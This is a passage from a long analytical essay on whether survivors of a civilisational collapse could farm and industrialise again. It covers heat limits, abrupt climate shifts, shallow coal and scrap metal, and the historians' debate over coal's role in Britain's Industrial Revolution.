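The limit was generous. As Sherwood and Huber put it, it applies to someone naked, soaked in water, out of the sun, in a gale and doing no work. Later researchers have also found that it arrives sooner than the 2010 model suggested. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites newer models in which 35 °C occurs in some years around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia once the world has warmed by 3 to 4 °C. Weather stations in those regions have already recorded brief episodes near or just above the limit, according to *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*

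Physiologists at Penn State University tested the limit on 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34, as described in *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*. Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then walked slowly or cycled lightly in a chamber while the researchers raised the heat or the humidity until the volunteer's body could no longer hold its temperature steady. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of 30 to 31 °C in humid air and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air. *Why not 35 C*, by some of the same group, explains that the 35 °C figure came from theory, whereas theirs came from measurements. In dry heat, the body is limited by how fast it can produce sweat.

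These experiments found the point at which the body starts to overheat during light activity, which is some way short of the point at which people die. Several models of survival at rest give higher limits in humid air:

- *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts six-hour survival within about 1 °C of the old limit when the air is very humid. In hot, dry air the limit for young adults falls to between 25.8 and 31.3 °C. Older adults at 10% humidity would die at a wet-bulb temperature of 21.9 °C, which means an air temperature of 46.4 °C.
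- Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, looked for conditions in which a person doing very little keeps a core temperature below about 38 °C for six hours. Their limits run from 34 °C in nearly saturated air to 50 °C in air at 5% humidity.
- *HomoTherm*, a 2026 paper, compares four models. One gives the familiar 35 °C and the others give more than 37 °C, partly because they let the skin warm up as the body does.

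The dry-heat results probably matter most for farming, since so many of the hottest farming regions are dry. Heat also kills at much lower readings than any of these. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in the heatwaves of 2003 in Europe and 2010 in Russia at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. Most of those who die in heatwaves are old, and survivors of a collapse would include few people with air conditioning. They would also need water. A resting person in comfortable conditions can manage on about a litre a day, while someone walking about in the heat needs four or more, according to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*

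The 2010 arithmetic can be roughly redone with the Penn State limit of 31 °C. A typical place has a yearly peak of 26.5 °C, which would have to rise by 4.5 °C to reach that limit. That corresponds to about 6 °C of global warming. For at least a few hours each year, light work there would then overheat a healthy young adult. People could survive those hours by resting in the shade, but nobody could survive months of such heat while farming by hand.

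### Farm work in the heat

Farm workers produce several times as much heat as people at rest, and they work in the sun. Jonathan Buzan and Matthew Huber estimated in a 2020 review that at 8 °C of warming, farm labour would be all but impossible in the tropics. Weighted by where people live now, the world's capacity for such work would fall to about half. They assumed nobody moved or adapted, so this is close to a worst case.

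Much less warming would still do harm. A study summarised in *Occupational heat stress, heat-related effects and the related social and economic loss* found that 3 °C of warming could cut the capacity for farm work by 30 to 50% in sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia. *Heat stress causes economic and welfare disparities across agroecological zones* simulates Burkina Faso's economy and estimates that lost labour alone would reduce output by 9% at 1.5 °C and 20% at 3.5 °C, with crop farming among the worst-hit sectors.

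Halstead thought the loss of labour to heat was a minor problem because, in the research he relied on, it reduced farm output by only 1 to 3% worldwide. The reduction is small because rich countries farm with machines and poor ones can send more people into the fields. After a collapse the machines would stop, and the loss of output would be much closer to the loss of labour.

However, the 30 to 50% figure rests on a safety standard for American workers, and hungry people would work beyond it. Field studies have found smaller losses. *The urgent need to adapt working conditions to global warming-driven heat waves* reports that output falls by an average of 2.6% for each degree above 24 °C on an index that combines heat, humidity, sun and wind. Growing a hectare of grain by hand takes very roughly 100 to 150 days of work a year, and at a poor yield that hectare feeds nearly three people. Two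 adults with three children would each need to work about 115 days a year to feed the household. If heat halved their capacity, they would each need about 230. They could probably manage this by working at dawn and dusk, but would have little grain left for anyone else.

Extreme heat would also endanger oxen and horses. Sherwood and Huber expect other mammals to have heat limits similar to ours, varying with body size and core temperature.

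Heat of this kind would not turn farmers into foragers, because hunting and gathering are also outdoor work, often over long distances. Where it is too hot to dig or harvest, it is also too hot to hunt much. People there would have to leave or die, and those who left would head for cooler places, where crops would also last longest. In Sherwood and Huber's simulation of about 10 °C of warming, even Siberia has worse humid heat than today's tropics, but people do farm in today's tropics.

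### If the Atlantic currents failed

An abrupt climate change might not leave time to move north, as gradual warming would. One possible abrupt change is a shutdown of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries warm, salty surface water to the seas around Greenland and Iceland. There the water cools, becomes denser, sinks, and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. The weakened current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Because of this feedback, many oceanographers think the AMOC could pass a point after which it would keep shutting down by itself.

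They disagree about how likely that is. Halstead reported in 2022 that models gave a chance of 1 to 5% at 4 °C of warming, and he suspected that the models understated it. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that researchers had greatly underestimated the risk and that a collapse was possible within decades. Three studies from 2025 point in different directions:

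- Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide or a huge inflow of fresh water. The current weakened in every model and stopped in none, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface.
- David Bonan and colleagues used observations to narrow the range of projections and expected the current to weaken by 18 to 43% by 2100.
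- Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at model runs that continue for centuries after 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% of those with moderate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the shutdowns that Drijfhout's team found come after 2100, and a weak, shallow flow remains in their runs, much like the one in Baker's. Whether oceanographers called this a collapse would matter little to people living on the North Atlantic coast. Drijfhout's figures are the more worrying ones over the long run, but the 37% is a share of a small set of model runs and cannot be read as a probability.

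A shutdown would damage farming by making the lands around the North Atlantic colder and drier and by pushing the tropical rain belts south. Paul Ritchie and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the share of Britain suited to arable farming would fall from 32% to 7%, mainly for lack of rain. René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen simulated a collapsed current in a world about 2 °C warmer and found that London would have a winter night of about −20 °C roughly once a decade. With around 4 °C of warming, however, the greenhouse effect outweighed the cooling from the collapse, and Europe ended up warmer than before.

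Many people depend on monsoon rains for food. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues compared several climate models and found that a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation made the rainy seasons of West Africa, India and East Asia shorter and drier in simulations. Lenton's group at Exeter, in work for the OECD, estimated that a shutdown on top of 2.5 °C of warming would more than halve the world's land suitable for wheat and maize.

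That is the worst figure for farming in this research on abrupt change. If it meant losing half the world's harvest, and survivors also had no factory-made fertiliser or fuel, which would cut yields by a further 48%, the harvest could feed about 3.2 billion people, provided none of it went to livestock or fuel. A fall to that number from 8 billion would mean an unimaginable famine, concentrated in South Asia and West Africa. But much of the Americas, southern Africa and Australia would still be growing food, partly because heat that no longer travelled north would stay in the Southern Hemisphere.

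A shutdown of the current would probably not produce the repeated climate jumps that Gowdy's argument requires. Most climate scientists do link the Younger Dryas, when villagers in the Levant went back to wandering, to a weakening of the same current. But a shutdown would be a single large change, spread over something like 50 to 100 years, and the climate would then probably stay in its new state for centuries. The ice age's repeated jumps happened in a world with huge northern ice sheets and wide expanses of sea ice, and a warmer world would have much less of both. A farmer's grandchildren would have a worse climate than the farmer did, but they would learn which crops it suited.

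### If the clouds broke up

The other abrupt change would make the world hotter. Low, flat sheets of cloud called stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect a lot of sunlight. They persist because their tops lose heat to the sky above. The cooled air sinks, and the resulting churning lifts moisture from the sea into the clouds. Extra carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead reduce this heat loss, which weakens the supply of moisture.

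In 2019, Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a small patch of the cloud sheet in enough detail to follow the motion of the air, and connected it to a simple representation of the rest of the tropics. In the simulation, the sheet broke into scattered puffs above about 1,200 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, and the extra sunlight warmed the surface by about 8 °C worldwide. The sheet formed again only after carbon dioxide had fallen well below 1,200 ppm.

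Halstead estimates about 5 °C of warming before the break-up and around 13 °C in total, and the last 8 °C might arrive within years or decades. In his table, 13 °C is lethal to crops in Kochi, New Delhi, Houston, Málaga and Guangzhou, but not in the other five places. If all his figures are 6 °C too high, crops also fail in Calgary and are within a degree of failing in Edinburgh and Moscow. If people had burned all the recoverable fuel first, the most likely warming before the break-up would be 7 °C, and the extra 8 °C would bring the total to MacAskill's 15 °C. The break-up is the only case in which heat alone seems capable of pushing farming back to a few northern refuges, and the change could come too fast for most people to reach them. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions could die, but billions seems more likely, given how many people live where crops would fail.

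It is also the least certain result in this section. Kemp calls it "one basic model", but he takes it seriously and notes that carbon dioxide could approach the threshold by the end of the century. That would require emissions close to the highest scenarios. The concentration is now about 430 ppm, and Halstead finds it difficult to construct a plausible path to 1,200 ppm. Gowdy forecasts that it could pass 1,400 ppm by 2300, which would cross the threshold, but current policies are expected to lead to much lower levels.

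The distant past is somewhat reassuring about plants. During the Paleogene, between 66 and 23 million years ago, the world was at times about 10 °C warmer than now, and forests grew close to both poles. Sherwood and Huber note that mammals lived through it. Those plants and animals had far longer to adjust than modern crops would have, so this shows only that plants can grow in a world that warm.

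### The claim that a billion people would be left

Newspapers and activists often quote population figures for a much hotter world, and readers tend to take them for research. In March 2009 the German physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, told a conference in Copenhagen that the planet could support fewer than a billion people if it warmed by another 4 or 5 °C (accounts differ on which). He was joking bitterly that scientists had at last produced a firm estimate of carrying capacity. Others later treated his remark as a call for population control, and in 2015 he complained that they had mistaken his prediction for a wish.

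Johan Rockström, another earth scientist at Potsdam, estimated that a world 4 °C warmer might not support eight billion people, or perhaps even four billion. In May 2019 the Guardian misquoted him as saying that such a world could hardly accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". It corrected the figure to eight billion that November.

Neither man published a calculation for his figure. The closest work is a 2020 paper in Nature Sustainability that both men wrote with Dieter Gerten and other colleagues. They found that today's farming could feed only 3.4 billion people if it stopped overusing land, water and nitrogen and harming wildlife, and that better farming and diets could raise this to 10.2 billion. They studied the effects of present farming on the planet and did not consider warming of 4 °C.

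The carrying capacity formula gives a rough check on both remarks. If people ate all crops directly, the harvest would have to fall by about 92% to leave food for only a billion. Even if survivors had already lost fertiliser and fuel, climate change would have to remove 84% of what remained. Models that reach 6 °C of warming show losses of 20 to 50%, so crop science does not support Schellnhuber's one billion unless one adds a catastrophe that the models leave out. Rockström's four billion would require a loss of 44%, which is within the modelled range, if the world went on feeding grain to animals and turning it into fuel.

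James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, came closer than either to predicting the end of farming. In 2006, also without a supporting calculation, he wrote that billions would die this century and that the few "breeding pairs" left would live in the Arctic. In 2012 he admitted that the climate had changed more slowly than he expected.

Even Schellnhuber's billion would be far too many people to live by foraging.

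### How long the heat would last

If farming failed, whether people stayed foragers would depend on how soon the climate became suitable for farming again. Carbon dioxide leaves the air in stages. The ocean absorbs much of it over a few centuries, leaving 15 to 40% of what people emitted in the air. Reactions with chalky sediments on the sea floor remove more, leaving 10 to 25% after 10,000 years. The weathering of rock on land removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

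The remaining warming follows from the concentration:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in ppm, 280 is its pre-industrial level, and S is the warming from each doubling of C. Kemp gives the IPCC's likely range for S as 2.5 to 4 °C, and 3 °C is the usual central value. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, the top of Halstead's range for recoverable fuel, would add about 1,400 ppm to the air if all of it stayed there. After a thousand years, between 210 and 560 ppm of that would remain, causing about 2.4 to 4.8 °C of warming if S is 3 °C. After 10,000 years, the warming would be about 1.8 to 3.5 °C.

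In the worst case for fuel use, the planet cools within one thousand to a few thousand years from around 7 °C of warming to a level at which crop models still show substantial harvests. That is a very long time for a state or dynasty, but Gowdy's argument depends on the change being permanent. If the clouds broke up, however, they might not form again until carbon dioxide had dropped far below 1,200 ppm, and the additional 8 °C of warming would last at least until then. Halstead writes of people stuck in such a greenhouse for millennia.

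The sea would rise for longer than the heat lasted. Halstead estimates a likely rise of 75 centimetres this century on current policies and 10 metres over 10,000 years. That would submerge the Nile, Ganges and Mekong deltas, whose flat, wet land is some of the easiest to farm by hand. The coast would move every century, so people starting again would do better to plant their first fields well inland.

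## How much fuel and metal would be within reach

Coal could help survivors rebuild industry only if enough remained where picks, horses and simple pumps could reach it, and no survey measures that.

### What the surveys count

Geologists call coal a resource if they know it is there or have good reason to expect it. A reserve is the part that companies could dig at a profit now. Shaffer, Johnston and Kinney (2026), in *Coal beneath Federal lands in the United States*, count about 323 billion tonnes of available resources under federal land outside Alaska, but less than 4 billion tonnes of reserves at the mines working there.

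The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) sorts the country's coal into three categories. The figures below come from its *Annual Coal Report 2024*, converted from short tons of 907 kilograms.

| Category | What it counts | Total, billion tonnes | Surface-minable part, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated reserve base | Mapped coal that today's machines could mine | 425 | 131 |
| Estimated recoverable reserves | The same, minus coal on restricted land and coal that miners would leave behind | 226 | 95 |
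| Recoverable reserves at producing mines | The working stock of mines now open | 10 | 5 |

Land restrictions put nearly half of the reserve base off limits, according to the EIA's *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025). Miners then recover less than 40% of the coal in some underground mines, where they leave pillars to hold up the roof, and over 90% in some surface mines.

These categories both overstate and understate the coal that survivors could reach. "Surface-minable" coal may lie under a hundred metres of rock that only explosives and huge excavators can shift. But the EIA leaves out seams too thin for modern machines, though miners used to lie on their sides to work them. The second category also leaves out coal that is off limits today because of property rights, which would hardly stop anyone after a collapse. The third leaves out mines that produce less than about 45,000 tonnes a year, though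 that much coal could have fed several blast furnaces in 1800.

The Energy Institute (2024) puts the world's proved coal reserves at 1,074 billion tonnes, of which 754 billion is hard coal and the rest is softer, wetter coal that gives less heat. About three-quarters lies in the United States, Russia, Australia, China and India. Our World in Data's *Coal reserves (anthracite and bituminous)* (2026) shows that this year's edition still uses estimates for 2020. Proved reserves are what companies can recover "under existing economic and operating conditions", which include diesel, electricity and buyers. The world mined 9.1 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), and at that rate proved reserves would last about 118 years.

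### Where shallow coal remains

Montana has more than a third of America's recoverable surface coal, about 35 billion tonnes. Wyoming has 10 billion, Illinois 9 billion and Texas 8 billion. The coal in Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia would probably matter more to survivors, because those states have good rainfall, farmland and large navigable rivers. Together they have about 22 billion tonnes.

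Britain dug very roughly 2 billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850. If people with simple tools could reach a tenth of the surface coal in those six states, they would have about as much as Britain used to industrialise. It is unclear whether they could reach that much, but it does not seem absurd.

Britain is the worst case. Its proved coal reserves are about 26 million tonnes, half of what it mined in 1850, and its last deep mine, which closed in 2015, was about 800 metres down. The reserve figure understates what is in the ground because it covers little more than the coal companies still planned to dig. Pockets of shallow coal also remain. During the strikes of 1926 and 1984–85, British miners used picks to dig coal from outcrops for their own fires. These pockets could heat a village but would not supply an iron industry.

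The best evidence that hand tools can still produce a lot of coal comes from Meghalaya, in north-eastern India. Miners there crawl along seams less than a metre thick and cut the coal with picks. Before a tribunal banned the practice in 2014, they produced five or six million tonnes a year, about as much as Britain did in 1750. Many of them drowned or suffocated. They also had diesel pumps and lorries, so survivors of a collapse would produce less.

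Australia also appears to have plenty of coal within reach. Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026* (2026) lists 73 billion tonnes of black coal and 74 billion tonnes of brown coal that companies could profitably recover. Most of the brown coal is in the Latrobe Valley, east of Melbourne, where seams tens of metres thick lie under only 10 to 20 metres of earth, next to farmland. By the agency's energy figures, a tonne of brown coal gives less than half the heat of a tonne of black coal, because it contains so much water. Once dried, it would fire bricks and boilers well enough, but it makes poor coke for iron.

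### The Wyoming comparison

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, thinks there is more than enough energy left to industrialise again. Her main example is North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018. That was double Britain's output in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. She argued that people could reach the coal "without particularly advanced technology" because it is mined from the surface. She finished drafting her analysis in 2020 and posted it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong.

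The mine's output has fallen since then, from 89 million tonnes in 2018 to 59 million in 2025, according to its owner Peabody's annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026). The mine still has coal. Global Energy Monitor's *North Antelope Rochelle Coal Mine* reports that Peabody blamed the decline on closing power stations, cheap gas and renewable energy. Wyoming coal is also damp and gives about 30% less heat per tonne than good British coal, so the 2025 output was equivalent to about 42 million tonnes of British coal. Rodriguez's comparison implies that Britain mined around 50 million tonnes in 1850, and the first official count, in 1854, found about 65 million. The mine therefore no longer matches Britain's 1850 output, though it comes close.

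Depth is a bigger problem. The remaining coal lies 55 to 140 metres down, according to Lohkamp and Kyle's *Technical Report Summary North Antelope Rochelle Mine* (2022), written for Peabody. Miners have to remove 4.8 cubic metres of rock and earth for each tonne of coal. They blast the rock and earth loose and move it with huge shovels and draglines, which are cranes that drag a bucket on cables. About a decade earlier, the coal was 15 to 107 metres down, according to Mining Weekly's *North Antelope Rochelle mine, US*, so the company has already taken the shallowest part. Along the outcrop, where people with picks would start, the seam burned away long ago and left only baked rock.

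Suppose survivors tried to open a new pit there by hand. The coal is on average 100 metres down, and the sides of the pit would have to slope at about 45 degrees to keep from collapsing. To uncover a patch of coal 10 metres square, they would need a hole 210 metres square at the top. Its volume is

V = h(A₁ + A₂ + √(A₁A₂)) / 3

where h is the depth and A₁ and A₂ are the areas of the bottom and the top. That comes to 1.5 million cubic metres. A labourer who shifts five cubic metres a day would need 300,000 days, so the job would take a thousand people about a year. They would get some 2,700 tonnes of coal, which the mine now produces in under half an hour.

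People would instead sink a shaft, as British miners were doing at such depths by the early eighteenth century. If the collapse came suddenly, they could also walk down the haul road of an abandoned pit and dig into a wall of coal some 20 metres high. That coal would be very valuable while it lasted, but this kind catches fire easily in the open air.

Flooding would probably be a smaller problem than in Britain. The site gets only about 430 millimetres of rain and snow a year, and the coal in its middle and eastern parts is fairly dry. Further west, the seam dips below the water table and Peabody removes the water with wells and pumps, so the pits there would flood once pumping stopped.

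Transport would be the worst difficulty. All the coal leaves by rail, there is no navigable river nearby, and the mine stands on dry grassland with few trees, about 700 kilometres from the well-watered maize country of eastern Nebraska. A horse pulling a tonne of coal there at 30 kilometres a day would need nearly seven weeks for the round trip. At 10 kilograms of feed a day, its feed would contain about a third as much energy as the coal. On rails, a horse can pull perhaps eight times as much, and rails already run to the mine. Horse-drawn wagons on rails carried coal to the Tyne for two centuries before locomotives did, so this method would be workable until floods destroyed the bridges.

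Rodriguez is right about the amount of coal, but Wyoming is a poor place to look for coal that survivors could use. Illinois and the Latrobe Valley support her conclusion better.

### Oil and gas

Dartnell seems right that oil, unlike coal, would be hard to reach. Edwin Drake's Pennsylvania well of 1859 struck oil at 21 metres. Companies drained most such deposits long ago, and much of what remains is offshore or locked in rock that drillers have to fracture. Old fields still contain oil, but they have lost much of the pressure that once pushed it to the surface.

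People with simple tools could drill deep wells. By 1835, salt makers at Zigong in China had drilled one just over 1,000 metres deep. Workers jumped on and off a lever to raise and drop an iron bit on a bamboo cable, and they burned the gas that came up to boil brine. But such a well took years to drill, and survivors could not spare the labour for many dry holes.

In northern Alberta, thick tar soaks the sand near the surface, and hot water separates it from the sand. Workers have to dig about two tonnes of sand for each barrel of oil and then heat the water, so this source of oil would suit a society that already had plenty of fuel.

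Survivors could manage without oil for a long time, since Britain industrialised almost entirely without it. Rodriguez notes that many vehicles in wartime Europe ran on gas from burning wood. She also warns that growing enough crops to run even one car on alcohol would take an immense amount of land.

### Metals above and below ground

Scrap metal would save survivors fuel as well as ore. A smith can forge a steel beam into tools over charcoal at about 1,100 °C, without a blast furnace. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap in the 1980s. Many hobbyists have since copied him.

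For copper, the advantage of scrap over ore is even greater. Miners in 1900 worked ores that were a few per cent copper, and today's average is about 0.6%. A tonne of old wire would therefore replace about 170 tonnes of modern ore. Scrap aluminium would be a resource that no earlier society had. Making a tonne of aluminium from ore takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but the metal melts at 660 °C, which a charcoal fire can reach.

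Hoyle and Brown's fear about ores was therefore misplaced for iron, especially as Western Australia still has very rich iron ore at the surface, but it is more reasonable for copper once the scrap is gone. Sulphur, which chemists need to make sulphuric acid, would also be harder to get. Rodriguez writes that miners have taken most of the easily reached volcanic deposits, though people could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, with more difficult chemistry. She thinks phosphorus will remain abundant for centuries, and that small farms could get it from crushed bones.

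Scrap does not last forever, because people lose some of it each time they reuse it. If a share d disappears in each round of use and a typical object lasts L years, the share left after t years is

(1 − d)^(t/L)

If metal products last 40 years and 10% of the metal is lost each time it is recycled, 59% remains after two centuries, 27% after five and 7% after ten. Unused metal also rusts, though heavy beams can last for thousands of years. Survivors who rebuilt within a few centuries would have more metal than they needed, but those who took several thousand years would be closer to the position Hoyle imagined.

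### After a second or third collapse

Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources for one recovery or even a few, but doubts that they would last through many. Much depends on how far each society develops before it collapses. One that burned as much coal as Britain had by 1850 would use about 0.2% of today's proved reserves, but one that reached our level of consumption could burn all those reserves in little more than a century. It would take the shallow coal of Illinois and the Latrobe Valley first.

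Metal would last longer than fuel because it can be reused. A second industrial society would inherit our scrap, add metal from poorer ores and leave most of it to a third, but any coal it burned would be gone. Alaska's coal is the largest unknown. Shaffer and colleagues think there are at least 127 billion tonnes and perhaps as much as 5 trillion. Little of it is near farmland, though a warmer climate might allow farming closer to it.

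### Coal that could heat the planet or wait for survivors

Because Halstead's estimate of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of recoverable carbon covers all fossil fuel, the warming from burning it depends heavily on which end of the range is right. The IPCC's rule of thumb is

ΔT ≈ 1.65 × C

where C is the carbon burned, in trillions of tonnes, and ΔT is the extra warming in °C. The likely range for the 1.65 is 1.0 to 2.3. Three trillion tonnes would add about 5 °C to the roughly 1.3 °C that has already happened. Methane and other gases would add a little more, which brings the total close to Halstead's central figure of 7 °C. One trillion would bring the total to only about 3 °C. The rule is less dependable for totals as large as 3 trillion, and Halstead's one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C is a reminder of how much worse things could be. He finds it hard to imagine that anyone would burn it all,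 partly because progress in clean energy would have to slow dramatically.

By the same rule, a recovery would need little coal compared with the amount that would wreck the climate. Burning Britain's 2 billion tonnes up to 1850 would warm the world by about 0.002 °C. Burning all of America's recoverable surface coal would add roughly 0.1 °C, which climate policymakers might barely notice, but it would use up the coal that survivors there would need most.

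In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues for leaving coal in the ground partly because easily reached fossil fuel might be crucial for industrialising again after a collapse. He thinks burning it now makes a lasting collapse more likely, which is another reason to develop clean energy, besides climate change and air pollution. Rodriguez worries more about the heat than about the lost fuel. By the time she posted her draft, she had become more pessimistic about recovery, probably mainly because of the risk of extreme, long-lasting warming.

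One objection is that surface coal, which could help a collapsed society recover, will not run out soon. At the 2024 rate of surface mining, America's recoverable surface coal would last about 340 years. India is a more pressing case. It mines about a billion tonnes a year, nearly all from open pits, and its reserves would last only about a century.

As demand for coal fell in the United States between 2015 and 2024, surface output dropped by 48% and underground output by 33%, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends* (2025). Power stations, which burn most of the surface coal, have been closing, while steelmakers still buy coal from underground. Falling demand could instead leave less coal within easy reach if companies closed their expensive deep mines first and kept the cheap surface ones open.

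Protecting particular coalfields would be hard. A charity that bought the federal leases at the North Antelope Rochelle mine could not leave the coal in the ground, because the government requires the leaseholder to dig at least 1% of the recoverable coal each year. Even a law against mining a coalfield would help only if it lasted for centuries, through wars and fuel shortages.

Survivors might also repeat our mistake. Restarting industry with coal would do little damage to the climate at first, but they might go on to burn much more. Unlike people in Britain in 1850, though, they would probably know from surviving books how coal affects the climate.

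I think there is a good case for protecting a few shallow coalfields near rivers and farmland, because it would cost little and barely affect today's energy supply. Saving coal in case society has to rebuild adds only a little to the climate and air pollution reasons for cutting coal use everywhere. Protecting even those few coalfields would be worth much less if people could start an industrial society with charcoal and water power.

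## Whether industrial growth needed coal

Britain is the only country that started industry from scratch, and it burned coal to do so. Economic historians have argued since the 1960s about whether it had to. They broadly agree on how much coal Britain used, but not on what the British would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

### The case that coal was necessary

Much of the case that industrial growth needed coal comes from E. A. Wrigley, a Cambridge historian of population. He called England before coal an "organic economy", meaning one that depended almost entirely on each year's plant growth. Campop (2024), the research group he helped to found, explains the term in an introduction to his ideas. In such an economy every trade needed land, even ironmaking. Wrigley estimated that making 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres (40,000 hectares) of woodland, so there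 could be enough iron for nails but not for railways.

In his 2016 book *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley estimated that the plants of England and Wales might in theory have captured as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal contain, though he thought the real limit was much lower. He wrote in a column for the economics website VoxEU that coal supplied about half of England's energy by 1700 and well over 90% by the middle of the nineteenth century. Until the steam engine, though, coal supplied only heat. Wrigley thought coal was necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not enough to cause it.

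Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, asked in *The Great Divergence* (2000) why industry began in England and not in the Yangzi delta, which he thought was about as prosperous in 1750. Both places were running short of land, but England had coal near its workshops, and its colonies sent it cotton, sugar and timber. Pomeranz estimated that replacing American cotton with English wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres (about 9 million hectares) of pasture. China had plenty of coal, but most of it was in the north, far from the delta. The northern mines were also dry and prone to explosions, so their owners needed ventilation and had little use for pumps like those that led to the steam engine in England.

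The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself in Britain and lose money almost everywhere else, because British wages were high and energy was cheap. By his figures, energy in Beijing cost nearly twice as much as in London and about twelve times as much as in Newcastle. Early steam engines burned about 20 kilograms of coal per horsepower-hour, so people bought them, and engineers had a reason to improve them, only where coal was cheap. By the late nineteenth century, good engines burned about one kilogram, and they were worth using even where fuel was expensive.

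Wrigley's and Pomeranz's arguments depend on a shortage of land, which survivors of a collapse would not face for a long time. Allen's argument would still apply, because it explains why anyone would work to turn a bad engine into a good one.

### The case that it was not

In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, Clark and Jacks (2007) tried to measure what coal was worth to Britain. Their method, set out in a 2004 draft, began with more than 200 leases under which landowners in north-east England let mining companies dig their coal. The landowners received only about 10% of the price at the pithead. If they had expected the easy coal to run out soon, they would have kept it in the ground until the price rose, or charged much more for it. When Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where deeper coal was much more expensive to dig, the owners' share in the 1740s was about 42%. They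 concluded that plenty more coal was available at nearly the same cost, and that mining could have expanded at any time before 1760 if people had wanted the coal.

They also estimated that the economy of the 1860s would have been only 0.2% smaller if mining had become no more efficient after the 1760s, but at least 23% smaller without the new textile machines.

They then considered a Europe without coal. Britain would have bought firewood from the Baltic and Canada, roughly doubling what households paid for fuel. In the draft, this would have cost at most 2% of national income in the 1860s, and industry's extra fuel bill would have added at least another 4% if industry had kept using as much energy. The published version puts the loss at no more than 4%.

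Finding enough wood looks harder than paying for it. By the draft's figures, English homes used about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s, and industry used nearly twice as much. At the researchers' yield for English woodland, replacing all that coal with wood would have taken about 29 million hectares. Northern forests grow more slowly, so the true figure might be 45 million, which is most of the forest that Sweden and Finland have today. Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic supplies would have been under strain by then, and they call their conclusion "no more than an interesting suggestion". A fallen civilisation would also lack the merchant fleet that their calculation assumes.

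*England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the science blog Soft Machines, calls their study a rigorous answer to an irrelevant question. That is a fair criticism of the part about mining, because how efficiently miners dug coal is little evidence of how much its heat benefited the people who bought it.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks useful knowledge drove the Industrial Revolution, and that scarce resources only affected its direction. Without coal, he argued, inventors would have worked on replacing it. His best evidence comes from Ireland, which imported British coal at two to two and a half times the British price. Outside metalworking, fuel was at most 4% of a firm's costs, so he calculated that expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than 10%, and lower wages should have made up for that. Yet Ireland did not industrialise.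 Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, argues that improvement happened in too many trades at once for any single input to explain it. She credits a new respect for merchants and inventors.

Both rely on a standard economic rule. If an input makes up a share *s* of costs and its price rises by a proportion *p*, costs rise by about *s* × *p*, or by less if people can switch to something else. The rule works well for small changes, but an input can be a small share of costs because it is cheap and still be hard to do without. Food is an example in rich countries today. Between 1875 and 1884, British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, but coal was a minor expense.

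The rule also assumes that the same inventions would have been made without coal. If Allen is right that cheap coal made the early development of steam engines profitable, the loss from having no coal includes every later machine that nobody would have built. Mokyr and Allen disagree about this, and calculations based on cost shares cannot settle it.

### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, looked for coal's effect in the growth of cities, because nobody has good figures for regional income so far back. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* calls theirs the most comprehensive study of the subject to date. It covers 2,180 European cities between 1300 and 1900. In outline, they fitted an equation like this:

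ln(Pᵢₜ) = aᵢ + bₜ + β(Cᵢ × Tₜ)

Pᵢₜ is the population of city *i* in year *t*. aᵢ captures permanent differences between cities, such as having a good harbour, and bₜ captures changes that affected every city at once. Cᵢ is how close the city is to coal, and Tₜ is zero until the coal-using machines of the Industrial Revolution arrive. β therefore measures how much faster cities near coal grew once those machines arrived.

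People might have found coal near big cities because that was where they looked. To rule this out, Fernihough and O'Rourke also measured the distance from cities to rocks from the Carboniferous period, about 300 million years ago, when much of Europe's coal formed. The location of these rocks does not depend on where cities grew.

Before 1750, closeness to coal made no difference to city growth in Europe. Afterwards, cities near coalfields grew substantially faster, even when the United Kingdom is left out. Estimates of how large the cities would have become without the coal effect imply that coal accounts for around 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900. That figure comes from the working papers; the abstract of the 2021 published version gives no percentage.

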